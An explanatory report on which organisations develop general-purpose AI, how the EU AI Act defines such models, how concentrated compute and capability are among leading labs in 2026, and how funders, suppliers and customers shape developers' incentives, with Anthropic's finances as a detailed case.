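# Who builds general-purpose AI, and what incentives they work under

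## What counts as pursuing general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI can do many unrelated kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, correcting a computer program or describing a photograph, without anyone building a new system for each. Familiar examples are the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most older AI was narrow, meaning that each system did one task or a group of closely related tasks. A chess program, for example, cannot transcribe a meeting, and its makers would have to start again, or nearly, to build a system that could. A few dozen companies and a small number of universities and public institutes now work on general-purpose AI. Several of the companies say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

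These organisations differ in whom they answer to and how quickly they need money. It is hard to discuss whether these pressures push them towards or away from more general systems without first knowing which of them are pursuing generality, and asking them does not fully settle that.

### How developers make a general model

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Here, "developer" means an organisation that trains general-purpose models itself instead of building on somebody else's. Developers set the parameters in two main stages.

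In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large and varied body of text, and often on images, sound and program code. The model predicts the next fragment, and a computer compares the prediction with the actual fragment and slightly corrects the model's parameters based on the error. Engineers call this self-supervision, because the right answer is already in the text and nobody has to label it. Predicting text of every kind requires grammar, facts, programming conventions and some reasoning, and much of the finished model's breadth comes from this stage. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples, or adjusts it towards answers that people or automatic checks rate well, until it follows instructions and does particular jobs reliably. The developer then runs the trained model for users, which is called serving or inference. The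 developer pays for pretraining once per model and for serving at every request. Both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars in data, staff and computing resources. It attributes earlier gains in capability largely to bigger models and bigger initial training runs, and gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and extra compute at the time of use. This shift matters for generality because developers choose which tasks a model practises in post-training, whereas pretraining on broad data improves it more or less across the board. A developer that relies more on post-training therefore has more control over which abilities improve.

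Paying so much for one training run can make sense because the cost is spread over many uses. Suppose pretraining costs F, adapting the model to one use costs a, and there are n uses. Each use then costs F/n + a, excluding the cost of serving the model. If F is $300 million (an invented figure of the same order as reported costs), each use's share of F is $100 million with three uses and $1 million with three hundred. When a developer builds a separate narrow system, the whole training cost falls on one use, but this can still be cheaper if that cost is small enough.

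The calculation holds only if a is small compared with F, which regulators, at least, expect. Under the European Union's rules, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* predicts that most fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) will stay below that threshold. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it fits the way companies build on each other's models.

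### The European legal definition

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, defines both general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems. A model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. A general-purpose AI system is "based on a general-purpose AI model" and can serve a variety of purposes, either on its own or as part of another system. ChatGPT, for example, is a general-purpose AI system based on the GPT models.

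None of this specifies how wide the range of tasks must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not list qualifying tasks, because the Commission thought such a list unfeasible. Instead, they treat a model as general-purpose, as a first indication, if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, FLOP for short) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission put language first because, in its view, a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which makes more tasks possible than any other kind of output does.

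The Commission based the threshold on a model with about one billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data, where a token is a word or part of one. A one-billion-parameter model would therefore reach the threshold after training on 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹), or about 17 trillion, tokens.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. It uses the compute threshold as a screen, but whether a model is general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can do well. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, only to transcribe speech. The model meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. A chess or weather model trained with as much compute doesn't meet the criterion because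 it doesn't generate language. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is competent at many tasks.

The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation. Its earlier reference list had included several models that took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, but academic groups and research non-profits had built these only for research, and the Commission judged them unrepresentative of what the law should cover. A university group can therefore do real work on general models without producing one that falls under the law.

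Even so, the legal class is large. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the compute threshold and another 126 that might be. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. This higher threshold is closer to what people in the field call the frontier, the level of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, although the frontier moves and the threshold stays the same until the Commission revises it.

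The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But 10²³ was still the working figure on 30 July 2026, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown. Three days later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers. On 24 August, its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information, as Mätzler, a lawyer, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

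### Why AGI is a separate claim

"General-purpose" describes breadth. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) adds a level of performance, and people disagree about which level. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and notes that this definition is vague. It also cites two definitions from OpenAI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", from the company's charter, and a later, simpler one, systems "generally smarter than humans". One could in principle check the charter's definition against the labour market, but it is hard to see what one would check the later one against.

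Some definitions are much less demanding. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, from the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Today's chatbots arguably meet that definition already, but people dispute whether they meet OpenAI's. So two companies that both say they are pursuing AGI may have different goals. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suspect that much of the promise of AI lies in general-purpose tools more than in general intelligence. They give the example of a Swiss army knife, which is an effective general-purpose tool even though nobody wonders whether it is intelligent.

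General capability is a more useful concept than AGI for following what developers do. It means how well one system performs across many unrelated tasks, including ones that are new to it. It comes in degrees, and an organisation can work to raise it without holding any view about AGI.

### Aim, conduct and result

An organisation's stated goals, its actions, and the system it ends up with can each be evidence that it is pursuing general-purpose AI.

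A stated aim is easy to look up, but anyone can state one. GCRI's survey of AGI projects relied only on published information, and found that corporate projects seldom gave profit as a goal, though many presumably seek it. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate how general their systems are. Altmeyer and colleagues observe that strong claims make good sales pitches, and that researchers competing for attention are also tempted to make them. Their example is AlphaGeometry, a system that solves hard geometry problems. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented it as a milestone towards AGI, but Altmeyer and colleagues argue that it is a very fast geometry solver and still far from AGI. That seems right about the system, but the laboratory may still have learned something from it that carries over to general models, which is presumably what it meant by a milestone.

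The relevant conduct is a combination of training on broad data, using a lot of compute and evaluating models on many unrelated tasks. Large compute alone proves little, since the outsized transcription model also used a lot of it. Broad data may only reflect what was cheap to collect. Evaluation is perhaps the most telling sign, because developers measure what they want to improve. A company that tests every new model on law, mathematics, programming and translation is aiming for broader ability than one that reports only transcription errors. All three practices are expensive, so they are better evidence than a mission statement. But outsiders rarely see the training data, and they often know only what the company announces about its compute.

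A finished system is the best evidence that an AI is general-purpose, but rather poor evidence of who is trying to build one. It appears late in the effort, or never if the attempt fails, and outsiders don't see it if the developer keeps it in-house. A company may also sell a general-purpose system built on a model it licensed from someone else.

OpenAI clearly meets every criterion. Its charter is about AGI, it trains very large models on broad data, and it sells a system that does many different tasks.

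A company that sells a general model without claiming to seek AGI is harder. Schuett and colleagues ran into this when they surveyed 51 experts on how "AGI labs" should govern themselves. They defined such labs as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and then added Microsoft and Meta, on the ground that these companies did similar research, such as training very large models. In effect they let conduct overrule the stated aim. For a study of safety practices that was sensible, because a very large model carries the same risks whatever its maker's ambitions, and it is sensible for incentives too, since such a company buys the same chips and competes for the same customers. But the label "AGI lab" claims more than the evidence does. A company of this kind pursues general-purpose AI; whether it pursues AGI, its conduct alone cannot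 show. The difference would matter if narrow systems became more profitable, because a company that never promised AGI has less to take back. (The classification dates from 2023, and companies revise their stated aims.)

The opposite case is a company that claims to be building AGI and has released nothing. European law mostly leaves such a company alone, because the definition in Article 3 exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the European Commission also counts a model as on the market if its owner uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. Otherwise, outsiders have no system to examine and must judge the company's aim by its conduct. Developers have to reserve compute well before a large training run, so their contracts for chips or data-centre capacity can become public long before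 a model does, and so can the kind of people they hire. A company with a large supply of compute and a staff experienced in pretraining is very probably pursuing general capability. A company with a stated aim but few staff and little compute may be sincere, but it is not yet doing much that incentives could influence.

When the tests conflict, a company's conduct should count most, because incentives affect how it spends money and staff time. Its stated aim still matters as a clue to what it would protect when money runs short.

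### What people mean by a "narrow focus"

Reports that an AI company is narrowing its focus can describe quite different events.

A developer that closes its consumer app and sells only to banks has changed its sales force and post-training, but perhaps nothing else. The underlying model can stay as general as before. Similarly, under the EU guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the large pretraining run, including fine-tuning it for a speciality.

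A company may be training models for one task, such as transcription or weather forecasting, in which case its product is narrow from the start. But a large laboratory can do this alongside general work, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaGeometry, so a narrow model is little evidence that its maker has stopped pursuing general-purpose AI.

Specialising can also mean giving up general capability as a research aim, and only this kind of specialisation ends the pursuit of generality. The signs would be that a company stops broad pretraining, evaluates its models on fewer and fewer tasks, and loses or reassigns the people who worked on the rest. This change is also the hardest to observe, because a company has little reason to announce it and can go on selling its last general model for some time. A forecast that business pressure will make AI companies "specialise" may correctly predict a narrower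 range of customers even if their research stays general.

### What an incentive is

An incentive is what an organisation gains or loses by making one choice instead of another. A developer that delays releasing a finished model for two more months of testing learns more about its faults but may lose customers to a rival. These incentives favour opposite choices, and they exist regardless of what the developer's staff believe or intend. Their existence does not prove that they changed the decision. Proving that requires evidence of what the developer did and some idea of what it would have done without them.

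Developers' incentives come from four main sources. Funders supply money ahead of revenue and expect something in return. Owners, and the directors who answer to them, can replace managers and redirect the work. Customers pay for some abilities and ignore others. The research profession offers reputation, which helps developers recruit, but it has its own norms for awarding it. Altmeyer and colleagues trace those norms to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1942 that scientists are expected to share their findings and keep self-interest out of their judgement. A researcher at a company that keeps its methods secret has conflicting incentives, because colleagues elsewhere give credit for publishing a discovery, while the employer may profit more if nobody else learns of it.

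## Who is building general-purpose AI?

The first lists of organisations working towards general AI were based on the organisations' stated aims. GCRI made one in 2017 and another, using a wider search, in 2020. Both are now too old to use as directories, but they show how much the results depend on where one searches.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects, most at universities or companies and most in the United States. For 2020, GCRI counted 72 projects in 37 countries. Its researchers read the field's journal and conference proceedings, went through older technical surveys and ran keyword searches on the web. For the first time, they also searched Crunchbase (a company database) and GitHub (a code-sharing site) and used suggestions from readers of the first survey.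 A project qualified if it described itself as working on AGI or did research towards intelligence at or above the human level. It also needed some public activity in the previous three years, even if only a blog post.

Most of the rise from 45 to 72 projects came from better searching, not growth. Of the 72 projects, 39 were new to the survey, and 24 of those had already been active in 2017, so GCRI revised its total for 2017 to 70. GCRI found 26 of the 39 through new search methods. Without those methods, it would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than its original count for 2017.

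The same correction raises the number of projects hosted by private companies in 2017 from 11 to 32. They hosted 39 in 2020, so the growth was much smaller than the original count implied. GCRI suggests that long-term AGI research may have begun to bring in short-term profits, but adds that a general growth of interest in AI would explain the new companies equally well. An increase of seven is weak evidence for either explanation. Academic projects fell from 21 to 15 over the same period, mainly because their leaders moved to other work or retired.

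A count of projects also gives each one the same weight. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, appears on the list beside hobby projects on GitHub, and the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic efforts to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

The researchers searched mainly in English and could not find projects that had no public website. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public website until later, so GCRI estimates that the 2020 survey missed about six more for the same reason. The survey also deliberately left out a much larger group of projects, those that worked only on deep learning (training large neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots) and did not explicitly say they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine one by one, and experts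 disagreed about whether deep learning could ever produce general intelligence.

That was a reasonable choice in 2020, but it excluded much of the work that led to general-purpose AI. A team that was scaling up a language model and never mentioned AGI would not have appeared on the list. The list also included many designs that have had little to do with current systems, such as programs modelled on theories of human cognition. Only a handful of the 72 projects went on to train leading general models.

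### Later counts

More recent counts are based on conduct or legal status, so they can't be read as updates to the earlier count of 72. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 publicly known models, up to about mid-2025, that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, the higher of the two European thresholds. They come from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

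The number 12 is approximate. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and it had to infer the training compute of several others from their test scores. When Epoch checked this method against models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Three of the 33 models are video generators.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, so this count leaves out developers that chose to comply with the law in their own way. "A few dozen" is about as exact an estimate as the evidence allows. It falls between the dozen developers with very large training runs and the longer lists of companies that have a general model or plan to build one.

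### The field at the end of 2026

The table below sorts the main developers by type. A standalone laboratory's main business is building general models, whereas a corporate laboratory belongs to a company whose other large businesses can pay for its research. The Chinese model companies resemble standalone laboratories but work in a different market under a different government. The new research companies, often led by former staff of the large laboratories, raised large sums before they had a product.

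Three American companies released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model as both Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented one model for the hardest projects and a cheaper one for everyday work. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) covered three general models, a generator of interactive worlds, and work on disease with AlphaGenome, a specialised system. The date for Alibaba's latest model comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade blog's list of releases.

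| Type | Developer | Country | Founded | Owner | Stated aim or approach | Latest general model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone laboratory | OpenAI | US | 2015 | independent | AGI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 Nov 2026) |
| Standalone laboratory | Anthropic | US | 2021 | independent | "powerful AI" | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 Nov 2026) |
| Corporate laboratory | Google DeepMind | UK | 2010 | Google | AGI | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (10–18 Nov 2026) |
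| Corporate laboratory | Meta Superintelligence Labs | US | 2025 | Meta | "general intelligence" | current version unconfirmed |
| Corporate laboratory | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | US | 2023 | SpaceX | AGI | Grok series, current version unconfirmed |
| Corporate laboratory | Alibaba (Qwen models) | China | 1999 (parent) | Alibaba | closed flagship model | Qwen4-Max (16 Nov 2026) |
| Corporate laboratory | Xiaomi (MiMo models) | China | 2010 (parent) | Xiaomi | open weights | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (by Oct 2026) |
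| Chinese model company | Z.ai | China | 2019 | independent | open weights | GLM-5.3 (by Oct 2026) |
| New research company | Safe Superintelligence | US, Israel | 2024 | independent | safe superintelligence | none released |
| New research company | Thinking Machines Lab | US | 2025 | independent | general models that users can customise | Inkling and Inkling-Small (by Oct 2026) |
| New research company | Reflection AI | US | 2024 | independent | reinforcement learning | a first open-weight model (by Oct 2026) |
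| New research company | Ineffable Intelligence | UK | 2025 | independent | reinforcement learning | none released |
| New research company | AMI Labs | France | 2025 | independent | world models | none released |

This section takes the stated aims of the large American laboratories from a comparison by the campaign site Keep the Future Human. The comparison dates from about early 2025, and companies may have changed their wording since. According to it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means something many people would call AGI. He had not explicitly said that he wanted to build it. Anthropic would be a doubtful case if judged only by its stated aim, but it trains some of the most capable general models in the world.

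Other developers include Mistral, a standalone laboratory in France, and Cohere, a Canadian company that trains language models mainly for business customers. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and also rent computing capacity to other developers. In China, ByteDance and Tencent run corporate laboratories, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun are model companies like Z.ai. DeepSeek, unusually, grew out of a hedge fund. Universities and public institutes also train general-purpose models, mostly much smaller ones.

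### How concentrated the frontier is

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into an "Intelligence Index". On version 5.0.1, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, each at its strongest setting, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as OpenAI's flagship model from two months earlier.

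The order among the three companies means little. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable drops to 62, level with Astra, when run one setting lower. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable at about a twentieth of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported by Mynavi News. That comparison leaves out nine tasks on which a substitute model had taken over from Fable. On a third test, AutomationBench, Gemini beat Fable in Anthropic's own results, according to TecAdmin. Each company therefore beats at least one of the others on some test, and a customer could reasonably choose any of them.

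The distance to the next group is larger. In October 2026, on an earlier version of the index, the five best models scored between 54 and 58, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, among the best of the models with open weights, scored 46. These figures come from FutureSearch, a forecasting service. (Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the leaders' higher numbers in November do not show that the gap grew.)

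A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap of 12 points, because nobody can say how much work separates 46 from 58. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on tests of cybersecurity skill, and that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag may be longer or shorter in other fields. If this lag is roughly typical, the second tier is close enough to sell useful products, but anyone who needs the most capable system has to buy from one of a very few companies.

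Compute is the other common measure of concentration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five American developers was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving models combined. The estimates are in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
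|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that its researchers often have to work back from electrical power or spending. For Google and Meta, they also have to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and other uses. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be in the opposite order to the one estimated. The estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers, so they don't show how far behind those developers are.

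The table is also a poor guide to how much effort each company puts into its next model, because it includes the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, whereas research had the larger share the year before. A developer with fewer users could have less compute in total but use a larger share of it for research.

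Together, the five companies use about 38 per cent of the world's AI compute. Their medians add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total in operation at the end of 2025 at around 16 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that a different group, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owns over 70 per cent of all AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

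There is therefore enough compute in the world, in principle, for more than five large developers. Much of it is in use for other work, though, and a newcomer would have to outbid its current users. Compute alone is also not enough to lead the field. Meta probably had about as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the top three scores on the November index. SpaceX, which owns a competing laboratory, has begun to rent some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

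These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. The order in the table may well have changed by the end of 2026.

### The new research companies

In June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only product would be safe AI well beyond human ability. It raised $1 billion within four months, with no product and no published plan for one. More than 40 such companies have now raised over $40 billion, according to Radical Ventures, an investment firm. The firm has invested in several of them and benefits if others find them exciting, so its enthusiasm should be discounted, but its figures are useful. Only $15 billion has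 gone to companies it describes as pursuing general intelligence. Many of the others work in a single field, such as biology.

Most of the companies that do aim at general intelligence are betting on a particular technique, which makes their methods more specialised than those of the large laboratories. AMI Labs and World Labs think that models trained on text will reach a limit, and that a better model would learn to predict what happens next in a physical or simulated environment (a "world model"). Ineffable Intelligence and Reflection AI rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, with feedback on whether each attempt worked. Other firms want models that keep learning after release, or that write a whole block of text at once and then refine it.

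These companies have released little so far. By October 2026, Safe Superintelligence had released no model, paper or product, and a launch expected in August did not happen, according to FutureSearch. Thinking Machines Lab had released two models, which scored 25 and 26 on the index, about 20 points below Xiaomi's best and more than 30 below the leader. Reflection AI had released one open-weight model, which was well behind the best open ones. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded after leading reinforcement learning at DeepMind, had raised $1.1 billion and published nothing. AMI Labs had raised about as much and had no public model.

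FutureSearch also forecasts when these companies might reach the frontier, with median dates of October 2031 for Reflection AI and 2036 for Ineffable Intelligence. These forecasts depend heavily on guesses about which companies will run out of money or sell, so they deserve much less weight than the record of releases. That record is also weak evidence about the techniques, because Ineffable Intelligence is about a year old and OpenAI took seven years from its founding to release ChatGPT.

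Radical Ventures cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. These two successes show that it is possible, but not how likely it is, because they leave out the companies that tried and stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the years before ChatGPT, and they had fewer well-funded competitors than a new company has now. Radical Ventures expects most of the new companies to fall short, but thinks one success could pay for an investor's whole portfolio. This explains how so many of them can raise money when few are likely to succeed.

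Discovery Loop, one of the newest companies, may not belong in this group. Jeff Dean started it after 27 years at Google to automate machine-learning experiments, and it does not plan to build a general chatbot, according to FutureSearch. If it succeeds, it could speed up the development of general AI without selling a general model.

### Start-ups that changed course

Inflection AI, one of the 12 developers on Epoch's list, set out to build a personal assistant and trained its own model, Inflection-2, with about 10²⁵ operations. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to business customers. That June, Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, which had been training models to operate ordinary software. Adept said that under its original plan it would have had to devote a lot of attention to raising money for its models.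 In August, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, and bought a licence to its technology. Character.AI then made more use of other companies' models.

China has had similar cases, such as 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023. In early 2025 it gave up pretraining very large models and turned to smaller models and business applications.

These companies stopped competing to build larger general models. Cost was a large part of the reason, as Adept said of its own decision. But in the three American cases, the founders and many of their colleagues continued AI research at Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The number of independent developers fell, but most of the work towards general capability continued at companies that could fund it from their other businesses.

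Radical Ventures treats a sale of this kind as the usual outcome for the current group of new companies too, but warns that the number of possible buyers is shrinking, since most big cloud companies already have a laboratory or a partner. If a failing company found no buyer, its staff would probably still get jobs at the large laboratories, but its technique might be abandoned. That loss would matter most if the technique differed from what those laboratories already do.

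Specialising early has not reliably protected start-ups from competition with the large laboratories. Magic and Poolside both concentrated on models for writing software. Radical Ventures cites them as examples of start-ups that the large laboratories overtook, in their case with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which both run on general models.

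## Who pays for the work, and what do they expect in return?

In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. Investors and lenders covered the loss. Many developers of general-purpose models have also relied on funders to cover losses, so their plans depend partly on what those funders want and how long they will wait for a return.

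Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it has published its accounts in a prospectus, as US companies must before they sell shares to the public. It published the prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

### Customers

Customers want useful work now, and most of Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use. According to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*, usage-based charges made up 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A customer that is disappointed, or finds a cheaper model good enough, can therefore cut its spending quickly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were already looking into cheaper models by June.

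So far, growth has more than made up for any such cuts. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that by the end of September, over 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning customers who had spent $1 a year earlier now spent about $9 on average. But these figures come from a boom, so they are poor evidence of what the same customers would do in a bad year.

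Customers' payments cover much more than the cost of serving them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that Anthropic also spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Customers are therefore helping to pay for future models, and if they spent less, there would be less money for research even if serving them stayed profitable.

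Anthropic also sells through the cloud services of three competitors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mint's *Explained* reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through them in the same half-year.

### Venture investors and state funds

Venture investors buy shares in a private company and usually profit only when they sell those shares, either in a takeover or after the company lists on a stock exchange. They can accept years of losses as long as later investors are likely to pay more. Anthropic's investors valued it at $61.5 billion in early 2025 and $183 billion that September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. The valuation was $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May.

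Each of these rounds gave the company more money but also raised the growth that the newest investors needed. Someone who invested at a $61.5 billion valuation could make a large profit even if Anthropic later disappointed, while someone who invested at $965 billion needed it to become one of the most valuable companies in the world and stay there. If growth stops, the next round may be at a lower price or may not happen, and the developer has to cut its plans or find a buyer, as Inflection and Adept in effect did.

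State funds have invested in the same rounds. GIC (2026), which manages Singapore's reserves, led the $30 billion round in February with the investment firm Coatue, and the Qatar Investment Authority joined the September 2025 round. GIC says it invests in companies throughout their development. This suggests that it can wait longer than most venture funds, which have to return money to their own investors after about ten years. GIC said it invested because of Anthropic's position in the business market, a reason any private investor might give. Governments may also hope for influence or early access to the technology, but an ordinary minority shareholding guarantees neither.

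### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Cloud and chip companies invest in developers partly because developers buy so much from them. Amazon has put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023 and has an option to invest another $20 billion, according to Mint. It has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. In a separate contract, Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If it spends less, it has to pay Amazon the difference.

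Amazon therefore gains from having Anthropic as a customer, and gains again if its stake in Anthropic rises in value. The stake carries no votes, but the terms of the investment still reward Anthropic for expanding, because each instalment depends on more capacity. A lender worried about its money might instead make profit the condition.

Other suppliers have done similar deals. Large cloud companies provided about $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, and the memory-chip makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also invested, according to Fortune (2026). At the listing, AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale.

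Suppliers can also back a customer's financing without providing the money themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up only for this deal. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom then covers the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

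Broadcom's promise makes borrowing cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that, because the investors it covers also get repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. This is good evidence that money was available in 2026. But only $4.5 billion of the chip debt lacked a supplier's backing, so the lenders were relying on Broadcom at least as much as on Anthropic.

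In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to a larger deal, financing another $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under its guarantee, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warns there that such guarantees may protect each lender while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole.

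Sceptics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales and make demand look stronger than it is. The test is whether money also comes in from outside these arrangements. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and compute costs of about $18.8 billion. That revenue, some of which may have come from its own suppliers, more than covered the compute Anthropic used but does not yet cover the compute it has ordered.

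### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table compares Anthropic's income and cash with its commitments. Most of the figures come from The Tech Portal. The October run rate and the amount due by the end of 2030 come from finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026).

| Item | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 |
| The same, multiplied by four | 67.8 |
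| Run rate at 31 October | about 81 |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | 131.8 |
| Raised at the listing, including the private sale to suppliers | 107.3 |
| Purchase and lease commitments, amendment of 2 November | 895.4 |
| Part of these due within 12 months | 69.8 |
| Commitments, amendment of 10 November | 900.9 |
| Part of these due by the end of 2030 | 451.6 |

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of it came from convertible notes rather than spending. The company had raised money through these notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the accounts recorded the increase as a loss. The operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in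 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

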